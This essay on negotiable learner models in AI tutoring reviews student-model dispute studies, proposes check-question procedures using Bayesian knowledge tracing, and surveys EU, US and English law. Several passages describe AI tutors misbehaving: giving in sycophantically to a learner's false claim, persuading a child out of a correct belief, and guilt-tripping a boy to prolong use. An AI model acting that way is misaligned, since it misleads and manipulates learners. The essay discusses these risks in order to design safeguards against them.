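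Mabbott and Bull, in *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model*, let students try all three methods. Many were more comfortable when the system had the final say than when they controlled the model directly. Bull quotes one of them calling editing "a way of cheating". Another found persuasion useful because the extra questions exposed a gap in their knowledge. But Bull gives ratings from only eight students, all adults, so ten-year-olds may have different preferences.

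The students had good reason to distrust editing. In *Accuracy of a Learner's Edits, to Their Learner Model*, Britland secretly planted two errors in the models of 20 students who had passed a university course in C programming. One error added a misconception and the other added knowledge, neither of which the student's answers had shown. Fifteen students at least partly corrected the added misconception, but none corrected the added knowledge. Judging by their answers, the students knew an average of 2.15 of the six topics, but their edited models credited them with 3.85.

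The false credit appeared as a correct statement about C, which some students may have recognised as true when they read it, so they weren't necessarily being dishonest. Still, a builder can't rely on learners to report errors in their favour.

Ahmad (2014), in *Users' Trust in Open Learner Models*, compared editing with persuasion in two groups of master's students. The 29 who could edit their models made 120 changes, 100 of which raised their level. The 18 who had to persuade the system made 58 attempts. Half of these left the level unchanged, 14 earned the requested level, 10 earned a smaller rise, and four lowered the level. The system's test therefore blocked many changes that editing would have allowed. Ahmad didn't test the students independently, so some of those turned down may have known the material. The two groups trusted their methods about equally.

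### What the negotiation experiments measured

Bull and Vatrapu argue in *Negotiated Learner Models for Today* that negotiation can make a learner model more accurate and help learners think about their own learning. The experiments mostly address the second claim, and do so indirectly.

In *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, Kerly and Bull (2008) studied 25 children aged 10 and 11, split into two groups matched by ability. All of them answered multiple-choice questions on six science topics, rated their own knowledge and saw the system's estimates of it, shown as smiley faces. One group could also discuss the estimates with a chatbot. In one exchange, a child who had got three out of four evaporation questions wrong asked for more questions and answered two correctly. The system raised its estimate from "low" to "good", and the child then raised her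 own rating to match.

The children used the system for two hours in total, over two sessions three weeks apart. Kerly and Bull measured the gap between each child's rating and the system's estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 and added up the gaps for the six topics. The total fell by 1.35 on average in the chatbot group and by 0.45 in the other, a significant difference. The chatbot group also answered fewer questions (35 on average, compared with 51). In an earlier trial, Kerly, Ellis and Bull (2008, *CALMsystem*) also found that the chatbot brought users' ratings closer to the system's.

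Kerly and Bull call this an improvement in the accuracy of self-assessment, but they measured only how well children's ratings agreed with the system's. A child who gave in to a wrong estimate would count as more accurate. When the two ratings differed, the first option the chatbot offered the child was to change her rating to match its own. The experiment can't distinguish children who were convinced by the evidence from children who just went along with the chatbot.

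Thomson and Mitrovic (2010), in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS*, let students challenge the estimates of their knowledge in EER-Tutor, a full tutoring system for database design. A student who disagrees with an estimate clicks on the concept and gets a question about it. A right answer raises the estimate by one percentage point, and running out of attempts lowers it by one. This process is closer to persuasion than to negotiation, the term Thomson and Mitrovic use, because the system always makes the final decision. It is also very slow, since a student whose estimate is 20 points too low would need 20 right answers to correct it.

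Eleven postgraduates tried the system for an average of 42 minutes. They gave it 4.5 out of 5 for ease of use and 3.9 for helping them learn. All were volunteers and three had helped develop earlier versions, so these ratings are probably generous. The study had no comparison group and did not test learning.

NDLtutor, a 2016 system for university students, starts a discussion when a student's self-rating differs from its estimate. It asks the student to justify the rating, follows up on anything the student has missed or misunderstood, and then usually asks the student to reflect on the discussion. Twenty undergraduates in Islamabad used it for three topics in data structures, rating themselves from 0 to 4 on each. The total gap between a student's ratings and the system's estimates across the three topics fell from an average of 1.6 to 0.65. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't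 show whether the discussion narrowed the gap or whether seeing the estimates would have been enough.

None of these experiments measured whether students learned more or checked the system's estimates against an independent test. They suggest that learners will use a challenge procedure and adjust their self-ratings, but give no reason to prefer a long discussion to a few well-chosen questions.

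### Who has the last word

The right procedure depends on what the learner is disputing:

| Type of inference | Example | What should settle it | Tutor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | She can't add fractions | New answers | Offer check questions |
| Source of an answer | She gave this wrong answer herself | Her account, unless she disputes many answers | Set the answer aside and recalculate |
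| Mood or goal | He is frustrated, or wants only to pass | The learner's statement | Replace the inference with it |
| Identity | English isn't her first language | The learner's wish | Remove it without asking why |

Suppose Ana's first three answers on a skill were right, right and wrong, and she says her brother gave the third while using her tablet. With the BKT parameters used earlier, those answers leave the estimate at 0.39. Removing the third restores it to 0.66. If she had answered more questions since, the tutor would have to recalculate every estimate from that point on, because each depends on the one before.

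A boy may deny being frustrated because he is embarrassed. The tutor should still accept his denial, because short replies and long pauses are weak evidence of a feeling, and it can help him without the label, for example by offering a smaller step after three mistakes. The tutor should also accept what a pupil says about his goals, but if the school requires him to study algebra, the tutor should record that requirement separately from what he wants.

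Guesses about identity are different because a learner shouldn't have to prove anything about her background to a tutor, even if the guess is right. Removing the label should also stop the tutor from guessing it again. She should keep any help she finds useful, so the tutor can save "shorter sentences" or "works with a screen reader" as settings without recording a reason.

### A dispute over fractions

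Now suppose that the tutor puts the probability that Ana can add fractions at 0.30, and she says she knows how. Her claim is some evidence, but she could repeat it as often as she liked, so the tutor uses it as a reason to test her. It sets three new questions without hints. The table uses the same BKT parameters, with a mastery threshold of 0.95:

| Ana's answers | Estimate after each answer |
|---|---|
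| Right, right, right | 0.66, 0.89, 0.97 |
| Right, right, wrong | 0.66, 0.89, 0.71 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 0.19, 0.15, 0.13 |

Three right answers take the estimate past the threshold, settling the dispute in Ana's favor within a few minutes. The estimate reaches 0.96 even without BKT's allowance for learning during the test. The simulated learners showed that the estimate should be lower for a slow learner with the same answers, so the tutor should occasionally include a fraction question in later practice.

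Requiring three right answers out of three would be unfair, though. With a slip probability of 0.203, a learner who has the skill gets all three right only 0.797³ ≈ 51% of the time, so the tutor would reject about half of all correct challenges. A better rule is to ask two more questions if she gets exactly one wrong, and to accept the challenge if she gets both right. Learners with the skill then pass 75% of the time, and those without it pass 1.4% of the time, up from 0.9% under the stricter rule. Allowing a second attempt on another day, with new questions, raises these figures to 94% and 2.7%.

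Suppose instead that Ana gets all three wrong. The tutor should show her the answers and describe the mistake without announcing that it was right: "In each of these, you added the bottom numbers. Would you like a short lesson and another try on Thursday?" Ana should be able to point out a marking error, such as the tutor rejecting 10/12 because it expected 5/6. EER-Tutor marks short answers by comparing what a student types with a stored list, which makes this kind of error easy to make.

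It is harder to decide whether a failed challenge should lower the estimate. Students may be afraid to object if doing so could make their position worse, as it did in four of the attempts that Ahmad recorded. But if the tutor counted only right answers, a learner without the skill could keep trying until she got lucky, with about a 13% chance of passing within ten attempts. A reasonable compromise is to count all the answers but never move a learner to a lower level because of a failed challenge. The tutor should tell her this before she starts.

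If Ana still disagrees, the tutor should record her view alongside its own, as the Mr Collins system did, and let her ask a teacher to decide.

### Giving in and arguing back

A tutor that runs on a language model can mishandle a dispute in two opposite ways.

A tutor may give in when a learner challenges its inference. Under pressure, the models in the sycophancy tests endorsed or were unclear about roughly one misconception in seven. If the tutor can also write to its own memory, it may record Ana's claim "I already know fractions" as the fact "Ana knows fractions", and her next lesson will leave out something she needs.

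An AI tutor may also talk a learner out of a correct belief. A language model can argue patiently and fluently for a wrong estimate, and a child may assume the argument is right because it is well put. Chatbots can change people's minds, as in the experiment where one steered adults towards harmful beliefs. We can't tell from the negotiation experiments how often this happens to learners, because every move towards the system's view counted as an improvement.

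Telling the model to be more agreeable would reduce the second problem but worsen the first, and telling it to be firmer would do the opposite. Three safeguards can reduce both.

The builder should keep the record of skills outside the language model's control. The record stores Ana's claim in one field and the tutor's estimate in another, and only marked answers can change the estimate. The language model can explain the entry and start the check, but it can't raise the estimate by agreeing with Ana or lower it by persuading her that she is wrong.

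Check questions should come from a tested bank, with an answer key or an algebra program to mark them. They shouldn't reuse anything from the preceding discussion. In an earlier trial of NDLtutor, some students who knew little submitted the system's explanations as their final answers to get a high score.

Learners can appeal to a person when the questions can't settle the matter, such as when a question is faulty or a skill takes a whole essay to show. EI-OSM, which Ahmad describes, lets students propose their own explanations and evidence, but gives more weight to evidence that a teacher has approved. The teacher should see the questions, Ana's answers and her own words before reading the tutor's summary, because reading it first may determine the teacher's decision. With two attempts at the check, only about 6% of learners who have the skill would still need to appeal, so the work should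 be manageable. While she waits, Ana can try the harder problems with support. Adults who study alone have no teacher to appeal to, so the vendor needs someone on staff who can correct the record.

A builder can test for both problems by planting both kinds of error, as Britland did. Half of the simulated learners have a skill that the record says they lack, and the other half lack it but insist that they have it. The builder counts how often the tutor argues with the first group after a right answer, and how often it agrees with the second group after a failed check. Simulated learners can't show how easily real children give in, so the builder should also read a sample of real disputes.

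### Learners who never object

A challenge procedure may mostly help confident learners. In the Islamabad trial, students who rated their own knowledge as low tended to accept NDLtutor's estimate without a challenge, and students with below-average knowledge mostly challenged it only on the easier topics. Some of the students who accepted the estimate were probably right to do so. But a learner who has spent months on easy work because of a label may also believe that label, so the learners whom the tutor has harmed most could be the least likely to object.

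The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how many errors there are. To find the others, a builder can give the same check to a random sample of learners who haven't objected. Suppose that a tutor says 200 learners can't add fractions. Ten of them challenge this, and seven pass the check. The tutor then checks 50 of the other 190, and 10 pass, or 20%. With the correction from the accuracy audit and this check's pass rates, the share of quiet learners who have the skill is about

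$$\frac{0.20 - 0.014}{0.75 - 0.014} \approx 25\%$$

That is about 48 learners, compared with the seven challenges found. With a sample of 50, the true number could easily be about 24 or 72, but it would still be far more than seven.

The builder should compare how often learners object, and how often they succeed, across levels of attainment and the groups used in the accuracy audit. If girls object half as often as boys, but random checks find just as many errors in the inferences about them, the procedure is helping boys more. Changing the button's label from "Dispute this" to "I think I can do this" might help, and so might having the tutor offer a check every few weeks without waiting for an objection. Learners are unlikely to object to undeserved credit, so only regular testing will find it.

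### After a successful challenge

A successful challenge does little for the learner if the tutor changes only the estimate it displays. Ana's next lesson should assume she can do fractions. If her low estimate is why she was put in the easier course, the tutor should reconsider the placement that day, not at the end of term.

The tutor also has to revise every conclusion that relied on the old estimate. It may have inferred that Ana isn't ready for equations with fractions, predicted a low exam grade and told her teacher that she needs extra help. If each entry in her record lists the evidence and other entries it was based on, a program can find and recalculate everything that depends on the estimate. The teacher should get a correction wherever the original claim appeared, because changing the record won't change what the teacher remembers.

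A label can come back after a learner has successfully challenged it. A summary from October may still include "Ana struggles with fractions", and the tutor may load it into the prompt every morning. A nightly import from the school's records could restore a background label that she has removed. Or the tutor might reread her September mistakes and draw the same conclusion again. Deleting the entry prevents none of this. The tutor should mark the old conclusion as overturned, exclude it from summaries and imports, and lower the estimate again only if she makes new mistakes after the challenge. Ana can still forget how to add fractions, so a successful challenge shouldn't protect her estimate permanently.

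To check that the correction worked, the builder can copy Ana's corrected record and make a second version, identical except that it never contained the label. The builder can then run repeated lessons from each, as in the test of whether an entry affects the teaching, and compare them to see whether the old label still has any influence. Each lesson should start in a new session with the tutor's memory switched on.

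The builder should look for patterns in the successful challenges. If 30 learners overturn the same inference in a month, the fault is probably in a question or a rule, and the builder should correct it for everyone, including learners who never challenged it.

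## Meeting the legal rules on learner profiles and manipulation

A school that keeps using an estimate after Ana has disproved it may be teaching her badly and, depending on where she lives, breaking the law. In the European Union, two laws are relevant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people rights over information about them. The AI Act, which EU legislators passed in 2024 and amended in 2026, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others that it classes as high-risk. The United States has an older law on school records. England has standards for AI products in schools, but they are not law.

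### Whether a tutor is high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, and its third point, which Limante (2026) reproduces in full, covers four uses in education. Two are evaluating what people have learned, even if the results only serve "to steer the learning process", and assessing what level of education somebody will get. The other two are admissions and detecting cheating in tests.

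Read literally, this could cover any tutor that uses BKT, because BKT evaluates what a learner has mastered and the tutor uses the result to decide what comes next. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an evaluation counts only if it contributes to a grade, a qualification or another final decision. The guidelines would apply to familiar cases roughly as follows:

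| What the tutor does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Gives Ana easier or harder problems during a lesson | No |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that her teacher uses to decide grades | Yes |
| Recommends to the school which algebra course she should take | Yes |
| Corrects an adult's Spanish in an app she chose herself, with no certificate | No |
| Keeps Ana on easier problems for a whole term | Unclear |

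The last case is unclear because the draft exempts tutors that adjust difficulty but covers systems that determine the most suitable course or module for a learner to follow next. A tutor that sets only problems without fractions for a term has in effect put the learner on a different course.

The draft may also be too generous to builders, because the Act's phrase about steering the learning process seems to describe exactly what an adaptive tutor does. The Commission could reply that a final grade also steers a learner's education, but a builder whose tutor makes decisions that last a term would be unwise to rely on that argument. The draft isn't binding, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still listed it as a draft on 30 July. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

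A high-risk tutor stays in that class even if a teacher approves each placement. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and a learner model is a profile in this sense. Profiling only removes the exemption from tutors that already have one of the Act's listed uses, so it doesn't make a tutor high-risk by itself.

A school can also make an ordinary tutor high-risk, for instance by using its levels to sort pupils into sets. The school may then take on the builder's legal duties. Under the 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the original builder has to help with documents and testing unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A school should check the vendor's terms before using the levels this way.

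The builder of a high-risk tutor will have to assess the tutor's risks, including risks to children, check its data for bias, keep technical records and state how accurate it is. Teachers must be able to understand the tutor's output and override it. Schools will have to tell learners when such a system is used to help make decisions about them, and state schools will first have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. In education, the builder certifies its own compliance, without an outside inspector.

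One of these duties partly addresses self-fulfilling labels. If a system keeps learning after its release, Article 15 requires the builder to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. This applies to a tutor that retrains on the results of learners it placed too low, but it may not apply to one whose model stays fixed, even though that tutor can hold Ana back just as much.

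The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. A high-risk tutor already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but tutors meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The duties were postponed partly because the official technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management, so builders can't yet look up an official way to measure a tutor's accuracy.

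### What the AI Act bans

The bans in Article 5 have applied to every tutor, high-risk or not, since February 2025. A large company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The first ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Another ban covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The company need not have intended the harm, so the bans can apply to a tutor that learned its tactics in training.

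Whenever the boy tries to log off, his tutor writes "I was hoping we'd finish this together." The second ban covers his age as a vulnerability, but not his dislike of letting people down. The message could also count as a manipulative technique. Harm is harder to show, since ten more minutes of algebra is hardly significant, though months of lost sleep might be. A hint that leads a girl to drop advanced maths could keep her out of a career, but the Act's preamble emphasises harm to health and finances, so it's uncertain whether a lost education counts. Most philosophical accounts of manipulation don't require harm, and they cover much more than these bans do.

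The ban on inferring emotions in education has no harm threshold, and its only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, the Commission's guidelines limit it to inferences from biometric data, which come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The law firm Freshfields notes that these include typing patterns. For a school tutor that tries to detect frustration, this produces some odd distinctions:

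| Evidence that a learner is frustrated | Legal position |
|---|---|
| She types "I give up" | Outside the ban |
| She gets three answers wrong in a row | Outside the ban |
| Her expression on camera | Banned |
| Her tone of voice | Banned |
| The rhythm of her typing | Banned |

A builder can't avoid the ban by calling frustration "low engagement". EPALE's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices in Education*, a summary on the EU's adult-learning website, lists using emotion recognition to assess students' attention and motivation as a banned practice. The guidelines treat tiredness as a physical state, so the ban doesn't cover it, though a camera may not reliably tell a tired face from a bored one. The Act allows emotion recognition by camera outside educational institutions, such as when an adult uses an app by herself, but classes it as high-risk.

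The exception for text is less secure than it looks. The ban's own wording doesn't mention biometric data, and the guidelines aren't binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, points out in *Prohibited practices*. Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, accepts the exception but argues that the main reason for the ban is the power institutions have over learners, which better technology wouldn't remove. That reasoning seems to apply to a pupil's messages as much as to her face. The safest design responds to mistakes and requests for help without recording the pupil's feelings.

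### What a European learner may see and correct

The GDPR covers ordinary tutors too. It applies to any information relating to an identifiable person, which can include guesses about her. A learner, or a parent acting for a young child, can ask for a copy and should normally get a reply within a month. The request usually goes to the school, because the school decides what the tutor uses the data for. Four other rights are useful in a dispute:

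- rectification: the school must correct inaccurate data;
- restriction: it must generally stop using disputed data while it checks them;
- notification: it must pass a correction on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort;
- objection: if it relies on a public task or its legitimate interests, a learner can object to profiling because of her particular situation, and it must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

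The right to restriction is easy to overlook. It would let Ana ask the school to stop basing her lessons on the fractions estimate until she has taken the check.

The GDPR also limits significant decisions that software makes alone. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a school might not avoid this rule by having a teacher approve whatever the tutor recommends. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. It is unsettled whether placing a student in an easier course for a term is significant enough for these rules to apply.

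Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for a learner when her school's decision significantly affects her and is based on a high-risk system's output. She can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but the article doesn't entitle her to a different decision. She probably can't use this right before December 2027, because the amendments postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, though not Article 86 itself.

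### Whether an estimate can be inaccurate

Rectification is the hardest of these rights to apply to a learner model. The leading case concerns Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an exam and asked to see his script. In 2017 the Court of Justice decided that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The answers showed what he knew and how he reasoned, and the comments assessed him and could affect his career.

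But the Court also said that candidates can't use the right to rectification to replace wrong answers with right ones. A script is supposed to record what the candidate knew on the day, including the mistakes. It would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two scripts or lost a page, or if a comment didn't record what the examiner thought.

Ana has a good case for having the answer her brother gave on her tablet corrected, because it is like a mixed-up exam script. Her own mistakes from September are accurate records of what she did. The estimate could be treated in two ways. If it is like an examiner's comment, it is accurate as long as it records what the software calculated, even if the calculation is wrong about Ana. If it is a statement that she can't add fractions now, a few right answers could show that it is inaccurate.

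*Nowak* doesn't settle this, because it concerned a person's opinion of a finished exam, while a tutor's estimate helps determine what the learner does next. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law gives people too little control over inferences about them, and propose a new right to challenge unreasonable ones.

Treating the estimate as a statement about Ana makes more sense. The GDPR requires data to be accurate for their purpose and, where necessary, up to date. The purpose of this estimate is to choose suitable work for her, and a faithful record of a wrong calculation doesn't help with that. Kupiec argues that emotion recognition can hardly meet the accuracy requirement because nobody can verify an inner feeling. A school can verify a skill with a few questions, so it has less excuse for keeping a wrong estimate.

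### American school records

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 lets parents inspect the records that a federally funded school, or a vendor acting for it, keeps about their child. This right passes to the student at 18 or when they start college. The parent or student can also ask the school to amend anything inaccurate, misleading or in breach of the student's privacy. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement that the school must keep with the disputed record.

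A parent can use this procedure to correct a record but not to contest a judgement. It applies if a teacher gave a B and the system shows a D, but not if the parent thinks the work deserved a B. A school could plausibly treat a tutor's estimate as a judgement and refuse to change it. A judgement that a language model generates during a chat and nobody saves isn't a record at all.

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), families generally can't sue under FERPA. They can complain to the Department of Education, whose most severe penalty is to withdraw a school's funding. An adult who uses an AI tutor independently of a school has no rights under FERPA.

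### What the English standards ask for

England's standards date from January 2025, and the government added sections on manipulation and cognitive development in January 2026. Chantler-Hicks's *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’* describes the standards as non-statutory, so a vendor doesn't break the law merely by failing to meet them. The standards refer to laws that bind schools and vendors, such as the UK GDPR and the Equality Act. A school can also make meeting the standards a condition of purchase.

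The manipulation section of the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) has no harm threshold. Products shouldn't flatter or mislead learners, use guilt or fear to motivate them, threaten them with losses or press them to do what their peers do. They also shouldn't prolong use to increase engagement or revenue. That rules out the message to the boy and probably the warning about a 40-day streak. Read literally, the section goes too far, because it rejects all "persuasive strategies". That could include persuading a learner to check each line of her working, though the section's examples suggest a narrower aim.

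Under the section on cognitive development, products should give hints first and a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also show teachers how often learners get the software to do their thinking for them. Developers should publish a plan for assessing the product's effect on children's development, with outcome measures and review dates. A good plan would include a delayed test without AI, but the standards don't include this.

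Under the standards, products should also look for signs of distress, such as negative emotional cues and spikes in night-time use. The standards bar other uses of data collected for monitoring and safeguarding, so a builder should keep these signs out of the learner model. A vendor that also sells in the EU should look for distress only in text, because the Commission's guidelines don't extend the safety exception to general monitoring of well-being. The standards also require products to avoid speaking as "I", so a tutor would need to say "These sentences are shorter" rather than "I've used shorter sentences".

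Davies, in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet the new standards. A tutor that met them all could still misjudge its learners, because the standards set no test for estimates of ability. They call for a formal complaints procedure, but it is for complaints about the software's safety.

### Which checks the law requires

For a builder who wants to run the checks on accuracy, background, placement and rewards, the position is roughly this:

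| Check | EU tutor that grades or places learners, from December 2027 | Ordinary EU tutor | English standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy audit | Required, with the method left open | Data must be accurate, but no set test | Evidence for the vendor's claims |
| Paired audit for background | Must look for bias, but needn't use this method | Not required | Testing with a diverse range of users |
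| Override experiment | Not required | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Check on rewards | Not required, though harmful manipulation is illegal | The same | No flattery, guilt or prolonged use |
| Showing inferences | On request, with an explanation of significant decisions | On request | A clear privacy notice |
| Correcting inferences | On request, if inaccurate | The same | Complaints about safety |

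The 2026 amendments allow builders to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, in voluntary checks for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, even in an ordinary tutor. Builders must show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A paired audit with simulated students usually doesn't need such data.

Some learners have no practical remedy. If an AI tutor explains less to a girl because of an assumption about her that it never stores, she has no record to inspect or correct, and she may never suspect that she is being taught differently. A boy whose tutor makes him feel guilty every evening may be unable to show significant harm.

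In October, Ana could have disputed the estimate that kept her out of the standard course. By July, after a year without fractions, her record now correctly lists her as unable to solve equations with fractions. The right to rectification covers only inaccurate data, so it helps her less as the label becomes more accurate. Discrimination law might help if the tutor placed her low because of her background. But none of these rules requires anyone to find out how she would have done in the standard course. A school that wants to know would have to write an override experiment into its contract with the vendor.
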